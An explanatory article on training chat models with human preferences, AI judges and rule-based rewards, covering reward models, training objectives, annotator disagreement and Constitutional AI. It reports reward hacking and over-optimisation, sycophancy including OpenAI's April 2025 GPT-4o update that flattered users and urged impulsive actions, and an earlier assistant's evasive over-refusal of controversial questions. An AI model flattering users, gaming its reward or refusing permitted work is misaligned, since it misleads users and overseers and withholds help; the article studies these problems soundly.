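# Human preferences, AI feedback and rule-based rewards for training chat models: how each works and when to use which

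## The three kinds of feedback and where they enter training

A chat model is a large language model trained to answer requests instead of merely continuing text. In much of that training, the model writes answers, a judge assesses them, and the training procedure makes the better answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people make the judgments. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another language model makes them. With rule-based rewards, developers write explicit criteria, and a program or a model applies them. Most current systems combine these kinds of feedback, so developers mostly have to decide which to use for which requests.

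The methods arrived in roughly that order. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) traces modern RLHF to 2017 experiments in which people compared the behaviour of agents in Atari games. Anthropic introduced the term RLAIF in 2022 with Constitutional AI, in which a model chooses between answers using written principles. Rewards from automatic checks became popular last. The Tülu 3 paper coined the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) in autumn 2024, and DeepSeek R1 made the approach famous a few months later.

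### The stages of training

Training starts with pretraining, in which a network with random initial weights learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3, which was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. There are no answers for anyone to judge at this stage, and the resulting model has learned only to continue text. In an example from Lambert, the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B is given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, John McCain and a law on internet gambling. Tülu 3 405B, which also went through the later stages of training, names Bush, gives the dates of the presidency and stops.

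Next, in supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers from a person or a stronger model. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a student asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment, and the demonstration recommends a polite acknowledgement, a reasonable explanation and a new date. Human judgment has already entered in a sense, since somebody decided which answers deserve imitation, but the model never sees a worse answer marked as worse. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, add that good demonstrations are expensive and that it is hard to write down one correct answer for qualities such as tone or harmlessness. People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

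Feedback in the strict sense enters training during reinforcement learning. The chat model, called the policy at this stage, writes answers, and each answer receives a reward, a number representing its quality. An update then adjusts the policy's weights to make answers with high rewards more likely. The reward can come from a reward model trained on comparisons made by people or another model, from a model judge that scores the answer directly, or from a program that returns 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise.

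The amount of each kind of feedback that developers use has changed a lot. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT recipe went through the stages once, with roughly 10,000 demonstrations, comparisons on 33,000 prompts for the reward model, and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Tülu 3 used about a million demonstrations and a million preference pairs, then finished with a short run against automatic checks on some 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek R1's training relied more heavily on automatic checks, with a long run on problems with checkable answers early on. Reward models for general preferences were added only in the last stage. According to Lambert, recipes have since become even more varied. The developers of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, for instance, train separate specialist models and then train one final model to match them.

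### From a preference to a score

A preference pair consists of two answers to one prompt and a label that says which is better. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many models. The question is who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions change, and suggests checking a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer, but the label does not record whether the reason was the name, the caveat or the fuller reply. A reward model has to infer the reason from many such pairs.

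A pair only ranks two answers, whereas reinforcement learning needs a score for each single one. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula of 1952, connects the two. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score $r$, and that the probability of a judge preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

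Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4. The difference is 0.8, $e^{-0.8}$ is about 0.45, and 1/1.45 is about 0.69, so the formula predicts that A wins about 69 comparisons in 100. Scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would give the same 0.69. A reward is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt.

To train a reward model, developers usually take a language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and adjust the weights to make the labels in the data as probable as possible. The loss for one pair is $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. If the annotator chose A in the example above, the loss is about 0.37. If the annotator chose B, it is about 1.17, and the update raises B's score relative to A's.

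The formula assumes that annotators share one ranking of answers and that their disagreements are noise around it. Zeng and colleagues derive it from a judge who sees each answer's score with some random error and picks whichever looks higher. If half of the annotators want short answers and the other half want long ones, a short and a long answer get about equal fitted scores, just as two answers that nobody can tell apart would. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well, which seems about right.

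### The training objective

With a reward in hand, the obvious thing to do is to make its expected value as high as possible. Standard RLHF subtracts a penalty first:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer that the policy $\pi$ samples for it, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from that copy's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Liu and colleagues justify the penalty on the grounds that reward models are imperfect, and a policy that can drift freely may exploit their weaknesses without getting any better. This is called reward hacking.

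The choice of $\beta$ strongly affects how often the model gives each answer. The policy that maximises this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. If the starting model produces A and B from the example equally often, the best policy with $\beta = 1$ produces A about 2.2 times as often as B. With $\beta = 0.1$ the ratio is $e^{8}$, or nearly 3,000, so the policy almost never produces B, although 31 judges in 100 would have preferred it.

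Lambert lists several reasoning models, including Magistral and Skywork OR-1, whose developers removed the penalty. Training runs had grown longer and the models needed room to explore, while their rewards, based largely on checkable answers, were harder to exploit.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a common algorithm in this literature. It uses a second network, the value model, to predict the reward of each sampled answer. PPO makes the answer's tokens more likely if the actual reward is higher than predicted and less likely if it is lower. It also clips the updates so that one batch of answers cannot change the policy drastically.

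Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so it doesn't need the value model. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and the sampling, and trains the model directly on the preference pairs. It replaces the score in the Bradley-Terry formula with $\beta \log\left(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\right)$, so training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

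PPO, GRPO and DPO don't depend on who supplied the feedback. PPO and GRPO can use a score from a reward model or a unit test, and DPO can use any pair of responses, including a correct solution and an incorrect one. Lambert reports that DPO performed slightly worse than reinforcement learning in several comparisons, but still recommends that most practitioners start with DPO on pairs labelled by a model.

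### Who judges, and by what standard

The "human" in RLHF and the "AI" in RLAIF describe who judges, while the "rule-based" in "rule-based reward" describes the standard, so it helps to consider the two separately. The judge can be a person, a model or a program. The standard can be overall preference (which answer is better, all things considered), a set of written criteria, or a known answer.

Most of the combinations exist. People usually give overall preferences, but the Sparrow project of 2022 used written principles to make its annotators' judgments more accurate. A language model can apply any of the standards. With a well-known prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, a model judges which of two assistants answered better. Constitutional AI adds written principles. A model with a reference solution can decide whether a new solution agrees with it, which is useful where correct answers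 take many forms, as with proofs. A program can match a known result or test a criterion written as code, but it cannot make an overall judgment, such as which of two condolence letters is better.

In plain RLHF, people label pairs of answers, but a reward model scores the answers the policy produces during training, because there are far too many for people to read. RLAIF can be indirect in the same way, or it can be direct. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) distinguishes a model that labels pairs for a reward model from one that supplies the reward itself during training. In the indirect form, the reward model adds its own mistakes to those of the model that labeled the pairs.

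*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) first trains a language model as a judge, then uses its written verdicts directly as the policy's reward. The argument for this is that a judge that reads and reasons can also score tasks that are hard or impossible to verify, while checks against known answers work only where such answers exist.

### Two meanings of "rule-based reward"

For the prompt "Write my professor an email of at most 80 words apologising for a late assignment", one rule could be that the answer has no more than 80 words. A few lines of code can apply this rule as an automatic check, counting the words and returning 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. The same answer gets the same result every time.

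Another rule could be "The email takes responsibility for the delay." No short program can decide that, so developers give the statement and the email to a language model and ask whether the statement is true. This kind of rule, called a graded rule, is a form of AI feedback with a narrower question, because a model judges whether each email satisfies the rule even if people wrote it.

The word count passes even an email that says only "Sorry". With the graded rule, judges may disagree about whether an email passes, for example when it accepts full responsibility and then mentions how unclear the instructions were.

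Papers from 2026 use "rule-based rewards" in both senses. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) defines them as deterministic checks of a final answer against the ground truth, often with an extra term for the format, since a program has to find the answer before it can compare it. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), a paper on image generation, applies "rule-based reward model" to a rubric, a weighted list of criteria that a vision-language model grades. OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards, a method for safety training, also use a model as the grader. A claim such as "rule-based rewards are hard to hack" may therefore be true in one sense and false in the other. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) says that rubrics extend reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks but make it depend heavily on the quality of the verifier, which decides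 whether an answer meets a criterion.

The distinction between rule-based rewards and AI feedback is even less clear in real systems. *AgentOmnia* (2026), a report on training models for agent tasks, describes a router that sends each of the policy's attempts to programmatic rules, to a rubric, or to both. If a programmatic rule fails to execute, a language model re-evaluates the attempt, so some of the reward counted as rule-based is actually AI feedback.

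### How the sources compare

Human feedback is much more expensive than the other two kinds. Lambert puts the cost of a single human preference at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and that of a label from a strong model at less than a cent. Programs give feedback faster than models do. According to *AgentOmnia*, the time that model judges take to write their verdicts has become a main bottleneck in training on rubrics.

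Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Collecting more labels averages out noise but not bias, so a model judge that favours long answers will keep favouring them however many labels it produces. The rule is practitioners' wisdom more than a measured result, and it understates human bias. Lambert's own book reports that training on human preferences in early RLHF systems made answers longer for marginal gains. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a programmed check can also fail outright, or accept an output that misses the intended requirement.

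| Source | Cost | Speed | Coverage | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, overall preference | High | Slow, so a reward model stands in during training | Almost any request that the annotators understand | Disagreement and inattention, with some shared biases |
| Model judge, overall preference | Low | Fast next to people, slow next to a program | Almost any request, with less certainty on hard ones | Consistent bias, for example towards long answers or the judge's own |
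| Model judge, graded rules | Low per answer, plus the work of writing the rules | Slower as the rules multiply | Requests whose important qualities fit into written statements | Misjudged rules, and qualities that no rule mentions |
| Program, automatic check | Very low once the check exists | Usually very fast | Known answers and criteria that fit into code | Rejects correct answers in an unexpected form, accepts bad ones that meet the letter of the check |

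## Collecting human preferences and training a reward model on them

Developers ask people for preferences because nobody can write down everything that makes an answer good. A rule covers only what its author thought of, and a model judge's preferences come from its own training. People notice qualities that no developer listed, and their judgments can reveal errors in automated judges. For instance, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and model judges favour vague answers far more than human annotators do.

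According to Lambert, a fairly small contract with an annotation company to collect these judgments costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks, with a delivery every week. The developers discard more of the early batches than of the later ones, while they and the company are still refining the instructions, and they hope to see the model improve by week four or five. Little of this work is public, and as of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers released all their human preference data and explained how they collected it.

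### Choosing prompts and sampling answers

The prompts determine which topics the reward model learns about. Two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, take most of their prompts from real conversations with chatbots. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines both datasets in detail.

For each prompt, the developers sample two or more answers, preferably from the model they are about to train or a closely related one. Models differ in phrasing and layout, and the reward model has to be accurate on the answers that the policy will write. Lambert cautions that the need for such fresh data is not well documented, although the repeated rounds of collection for Llama 2 and early versions of Claude are consistent with it. The answers don't have to be good, because the label can still record which of two wrong answers is less wrong.

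### Finding annotators and instructing them

Crowd workers are easy to recruit in large numbers and can judge whether an explanation is clear or a reply tactful, but they are a poor choice for checking a proof. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a preference for fluent but wrong answers among the common errors in preference data, and recommends countering it with expert labels, fact-checking and retrieved sources. Experts are scarce, however. According to Lambert, developers have to book annotators for mathematics and coding weeks ahead.

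Annotation instructions can be long documents with many priorities and corner cases. Where they are vague, annotators fall back on their own habits. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "helpful", which one annotator may read as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable. Each may apply their reading consistently, so asking the same question twice will not expose the problem. Developers have to interview annotators about how they understood the criterion, or compare how different groups answer several questions about the same quality.

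### Comparisons, ratings and thumbs

Most teams show annotators two answers and ask which is better, often on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. An early Anthropic interface used an eight-point scale with no tie, but the developers reduced each label to a win or a loss when they trained the reward model.

In HelpSteer2, annotators rate each answer separately from 1 to 5. Ratings can record that both answers were poor, which a comparison can't, and developers can turn them into preference pairs by subtracting one rating from the other. But annotators don't always use a scale consistently. In the PRISM dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found someone who rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

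Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons collect feedback at almost no cost from users who had a real reason to ask. But each rating applies to one answer on its own, so developers need a training method that accepts single labels, or have to turn the ratings into a reward signal. Users also often rate an answer before they could know whether it was right.

Better interfaces can make comparisons a little more accurate. In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested a tool that uses GPT-4 to split two answers into individual claims. It fades the claims that are less relevant to the question and links similar claims across the two answers. In a study with 160 participants, accuracy rose from 61.6% with the ordinary interface to 66.3% with the tool, and each comparison took 18 seconds longer on average. Accuracy rose by 6.4 percentage points among participants who were less than fully certain.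 Some participants preferred the ordinary interface for simple questions, and Shi and colleagues consider the tool unsuitable for judging tone or style.

"Accuracy" in this study means agreement with the labels in HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic collected from crowd workers, so some of the remaining "errors" may be differences of opinion. Shi and colleagues also removed questions that required professional knowledge, so it is unclear whether splitting answers into claims helps people find mistakes in answers they can't easily check.

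### How far annotators agree

Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if annotators agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Zhang and colleagues used a version that counts large disagreements more heavily and got low values, 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Setting aside cases in which everyone had at most a slight preference, annotators favoured different answers in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2.

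When Zhang and colleagues read samples of the disputed pairs, they mostly found differences in taste rather than carelessness. For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer discussed the factors to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Length contributed to 38% of the disagreements sampled from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2. Prompts with more than one reasonable interpretation accounted for about a fifth in each. Factual or other errors in the answers contributed to 14% and 24%, respectively, and annotators can miss such errors or weigh them differently.

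*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) analyses the same two datasets and treats disagreement as a sign of annotator quality. It estimates a reliability score for each annotator, where 0.5 is roughly chance. The scores average 0.646 in MultiPref and 0.617 in HelpSteer2, and some MultiPref annotators score below 0.4. Training then gives less weight to labels from annotators with low scores. This makes sense for people who click at random, but someone who consistently prefers short answers in a group that prefers long ones would presumably get a low score too.

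Asking the same person twice helps to separate the two cases, since a person with unusual tastes should answer much the same way both times. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated or nearly repeated items in existing datasets. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs of ratings (20%) differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PluriHarms, whose annotators rate how harmful a prompt is, 16.7% of the ratings of equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing.

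The less consistent annotators in PluriHarms gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent ones, so the inconsistency did not average out. Removing them reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. The consistent annotators aren't necessarily right, because anyone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent, which could explain part of the gap. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators improves the reward model.

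### What the reward model makes of divided labels

When several people label the same pair of responses, developers commonly train on the majority vote. The published version of the HelpSteer2 dataset leaves out the pairs with the most disagreement. Either way, the reward model's training data doesn't show that people disagreed.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect with a reward model that predicts HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 ratings. On pairs where the annotators agreed, the model's scores for the two answers differed by 1.57 points on average. The gap was still 1.34 where annotators strongly preferred opposite answers, compared with 0.86 for pairs that most annotators considered a tie. A policy trained on this reward is therefore rewarded almost as strongly for taking one side of a dispute as for giving an answer that everybody prefers. Training on every individual label didn't solve the problem.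 A reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each answer was better at identifying disputed pairs, raising AUROC (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) by 0.16.

Reward models can also exaggerate the preferences they learn from people. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tested them on pairs of answers in which one was the other rewritten to add length, jargon, vagueness, flattery or structure. The reward models' preferences differed from people's by more than 50% for vagueness and jargon, but by only about 15% for structure, such as lists. Developers whose model has become wordy should therefore check both the labels and the reward model.

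### The preference for agreement

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user who should be corrected. A common explanation is that annotators prefer answers that agree with the user. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Preference Data to Personalization* on three human preference datasets, using a language model to grade how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim was valid. In HH-RLHF, annotators preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on answers to their own questions, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collects diverse values from annotators in five countries.

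Some of this preference is reasonable, because users are often right. Cases where the user makes an invalid moral or interpersonal claim are more informative. In those cases, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, whose annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. So human feedback doesn't necessarily reward flattery. Whether it does seems to depend on who the annotators are, which prompts they see and what the developers ask them to judge.

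A weak preference in the labels can have a large effect after training. Suppose the starting model endorses a user's false claim in 20% of its answers, and annotators choose an endorsing answer over a correcting one in 55 comparisons out of 100. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a score difference of about 0.2. The best policy under the standard objective then endorses the claim in about 23% of its answers with $\beta = 1$, and in 65% with $\beta = 0.1$.

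In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse this mechanism in general. Under light optimisation, sycophancy rises if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones, but it rises very little if the starting model almost never endorses the false claim. They also tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one, scoring 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each prompt. Agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. As they sampled more answers and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the rest.

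They conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, because someone who holds the mistaken belief in the prompt will tend to like an answer that repeats it. The high figure for Chatbot Arena fits this, but the three datasets differ in many other ways. Lambert points out that using separate labellers makes long conversations hard to collect, because each new message has to follow from the answer just chosen.

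### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025, and began rolling it back three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. A shorter statement a few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI didn't quantify the effect of the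 ratings in either account, so they are a likely cause among several.

The tests before release did not stop the update. Automated evaluations looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI went with the positive results from users, which it later called the wrong decision. The user trial was a weak safeguard against sycophancy because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and on other immediate reactions. Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

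### Over-optimisation of the reward model

Researchers often use the term "over-optimisation" for the hacking of a learned reward model, which can happen even when the labels are sound. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurement of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a policy against a small model and tracked how the large model scored the policy's outputs. This design shows how far a reward model departs from its labeller, but it can't detect faults in the labels, such as a preference for answers that agree with the labeller.

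The large model's score first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. For best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, the true reward followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty). The true reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted the curve on values of $n$ up to 1,000 and then used it to predict results up to 60,000. With reinforcement learning, $\beta \log d$ replaces $\beta d$.

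More data and larger reward models gave better results, but below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. The KL penalty did not improve the best trade-off between true reward and distance from the starting model. It acted much like stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

Random error can explain only part of the pattern. If the measured reward is the true reward plus independent noise of equal variance, and both are normally distributed, each extra point of measured reward brings half a point of true reward on average. That would slow the improvement but not reverse it. The reversal probably happens because optimisation leads the policy to write answers unlike any in the training pairs, and the reward model's errors on such answers can be larger and less random.

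Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO and similar methods follow the same kind of curve, with quality judged by GPT-4. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues had no clean law for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one in which the best achievable gain grows roughly as

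$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developers allow. The part about data has a simple explanation. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and if quality is normally distributed, the expected lead of the best of $m$ answers over the average grows only as the square root of $\log m$.

Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter model as the labeller and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted well, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. Growth in proportion to $M$ or its square root fitted much worse. Under the formula, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons adds about 90% as much as going from 3,000 to 30,000 but costs ten times as much, so developers have good reason to choose carefully which labels to buy. The formula also implies that they should let the policy move further from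 its starting point as they collect more data, but only in proportion to $\log M$.

### Collecting again as the policy changes

Developers can also collect new comparisons of the trained policy's answers, retrain the reward model on them and optimise the policy again. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds on a policy with 410 million parameters, using a larger reward model instead of people to compare the answers. Over-optimisation decreased with each round but did not disappear, and for most methods the gains diminished after the third round.

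Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked much better than using only the latest ones. Wolf and colleagues also found that starting each round from the supervised fine-tuned model was the robust choice, while policies continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

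## Replacing human labels with a model judge

Developers can replace the annotators with a language model, much as the experiments on over-optimisation replaced them with a large reward model. In the simplest version, the rest of RLHF stays the same.

### Labelling pairs for a reward model

The judge's prompt in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) starts with a preamble that explains the task, sometimes followed by a few worked examples. It then gives the user's text and two candidate answers, and ends with a line such as "Preferred Response=". Lee and colleagues take the probabilities the judge gives to "1" and "2" as the next token and rescale them to add up to 1. If "1" has a probability of 0.6 and "2" has 0.2, the label is 0.75 for the first answer and 0.25 for the second.

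This is a soft label, and it preserves the judge's uncertainty, which a plain win or loss would lose. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the loss for a label of 0.75 is lowest when the two scores differ by about 1.1. With a label of 1, the loss keeps falling as the scores move further apart.

The order of the answers can affect the judge's choice, so Lee and colleagues have the judge compare each pair twice, with the answers swapped, and average the results. Suppose the judge gives answer A a score of 0.8 when A comes first and 0.3 when it comes second. The average is 0.55, close to a tie, which makes sense because the judge favoured whichever answer came first. In their tests, the smallest judge chose the same position both times for 56% of the pairs, and the largest did so for 18%.

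The judge can also write out its reasoning before it chooses an answer. In that case, the prompt ends with a request to discuss the answers and explain which is better. Lee and colleagues then append the judge's explanation to the prompt and ask for "1" or "2".

"RLAIF vs. RLHF" compared prompts for a model judge by how often the judge's choice matched a human annotator's. The judges were PaLM 2 models, released by Google in 2023. With a short instruction to say which summary is better, the largest judge agreed with people on 76.1% of pairs. Adding definitions of coherence, accuracy and coverage raised this to 77.4%, and also having the judge reason before choosing raised it to 78.0%. For helpfulness in dialogue, reasoning raised agreement from 67.8% to 69.1% with the short instruction, but the gain disappeared with detailed instructions. Worked examples helped only with harmlessness, where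 two of them raised agreement from 69.4% to 72.1%.

The size of the judge mattered much more than the wording of its prompt. On pairs of summaries, agreement with human annotators fell from 78.0% with the largest PaLM 2 model to 73.8% with a smaller one and 62.7% with the smallest. Lee and colleagues compare the 78% with an estimate that human annotators agree with each other on 73 to 77% of such pairs. This comparison probably overstates the judge's performance, since they tested it only on pairs for which the annotators had reported high confidence.

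### Scoring answers during training

A trained reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's answers change. With direct scoring, the judge itself reads every new answer and supplies the reward. Lee and colleagues ask it for a score from 1 to 10, take the probability $P(i \mid x,y)$ that it gives to each score $i$, and compute the average:

$$s(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid x,y)$$

One method averages the judge's possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge gives it, and then rescales the result to lie between −1 and 1. If the judge gives probabilities of 0.2 to a 6, 0.5 to a 7 and 0.3 to an 8, the average is 7.1 before rescaling. Two answers can therefore earn different rewards even if 7 is the most likely score for both.

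Direct scoring saves developers the work of labelling pairs and training a reward model, and the order of answers no longer matters because the judge scores them one at a time. But the judge has to run on every answer the policy samples. A judge that only labels pairs runs before reinforcement learning starts, so developers can use a larger one. Lee and colleagues used their smallest model for direct scoring to save computing power. Reward hacking is also still possible with direct scoring, because the policy can learn what a fixed judge overrates.

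### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced RLAIF, using a model both to judge answers and to rewrite them. The goal was to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harmfulness. The researchers had trained their earlier assistant on human feedback, and crowd workers had rewarded evasive answers. That assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions, and one objectionable request could make it evasive for the rest of a conversation.

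The "constitution" was a short list of principles that Bai and colleagues wrote fairly ad hoc for research. It had 16 principles for rewriting answers and 16 for comparing them. For the rewriting stage, which came first, they took a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts that people had designed to provoke harmful answers. In one example, the prompt was a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. They then asked the model to identify what was harmful in its answer, and it replied that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. When they asked it to rewrite the answer, it advised against hacking the wifi.

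Bai and colleagues repeated the critique and revision four times for each prompt, drawing a principle at random each time. People had written 42,496 of the roughly 183,000 prompts, and a model had written the rest. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions and on ordinary helpful answers. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models revised their answers almost as well without them. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

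In the reinforcement learning stage, the fine-tuned model generated two answers to each harmful prompt. A judge model then compared them, using the conversation and one randomly chosen principle. One principle was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...". Bai and colleagues trained the reward model on 182,831 of these AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so RLAIF originally used both AI and human feedback.

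Soft labels worked much better than plain wins and losses. They were harder to get when the judge reasoned first, because its explanation usually committed it to one answer and pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues solved this by clamping the labels between 0.4 and 0.6. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a label of 0.99 corresponds to a score difference of about 4.6, and a label of 0.6 to only about 0.4. Without the clamping, the policy learned to give more extreme answers.

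Averaging over several explanations is another way to recover the judge's uncertainty, but the evidence is mixed. Bai and colleagues found that averaging five slightly improved accuracy on their test questions. Lee and colleagues averaged 16, and agreement with people fell from 78.0% to as low as 72.8% when the sampling was most random.

In more than 18,000 comparisons, crowd workers found the policies trained on AI harmlessness labels less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than the one trained on human harmlessness labels. The policies trained on AI labels were also almost never evasive. However, these crowd workers had instructions to prefer an answer that explains its objections over an equally harmless evasion, while the people who supplied the human training labels had simply chosen the more harmless answer. Some of the advantage may therefore have come from better instructions,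 which human annotators could have followed too. Still, changing the instructions for a model judge only requires editing a few principles and rerunning the labelling, instead of commissioning new human labels.

AI labels didn't prevent over-optimisation. Policies trained for too long became harsh towards people who asked harmful questions, or added stock phrases telling them they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

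### Human and AI labels compared

Lee and colleagues compared human and AI labels for the same pairs, which Constitutional AI had not done. They used existing human preference data for three tasks: summarising Reddit posts (92,000 comparisons), helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue (more than 40,000 each). They then had the largest PaLM 2 model label the same pairs. For each task, they trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each to train a policy. The policies and reward models were all versions of the smallest PaLM 2.

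Human raters ranked the different models' summaries and helpful dialogue answers without ties. For harmless dialogue, they marked each answer as harmful or harmless, because many answers were equally safe and therefore hard to rank. Three people rated each of roughly 2,000 sets of answers.

| Training | Summaries preferred to the starting model's | Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | Harmless replies |
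|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 64% |
| RLHF | 73% | 64% | 76% |
| RLAIF, large judge | 71% | 63% | 88% |
| RLAIF, judge the size of the policy | 68% | – | – |
| Direct scoring, judge the size of the policy | 74% | 66% | – |

When raters compared RLAIF with RLHF directly, they preferred the RLAIF policy's summaries 50% of the time and its helpful replies 52% of the time. Neither figure differs significantly from an even split.

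Both methods made summaries longer. The starting model's summaries averaged 132 characters, compared with 164 for RLAIF and 161 for RLHF. Correcting statistically for length lowered the win rates over the starting model to 59% for RLAIF and 61% for RLHF. So length explains much of the apparent improvement in summaries, but not why the two methods performed similarly.

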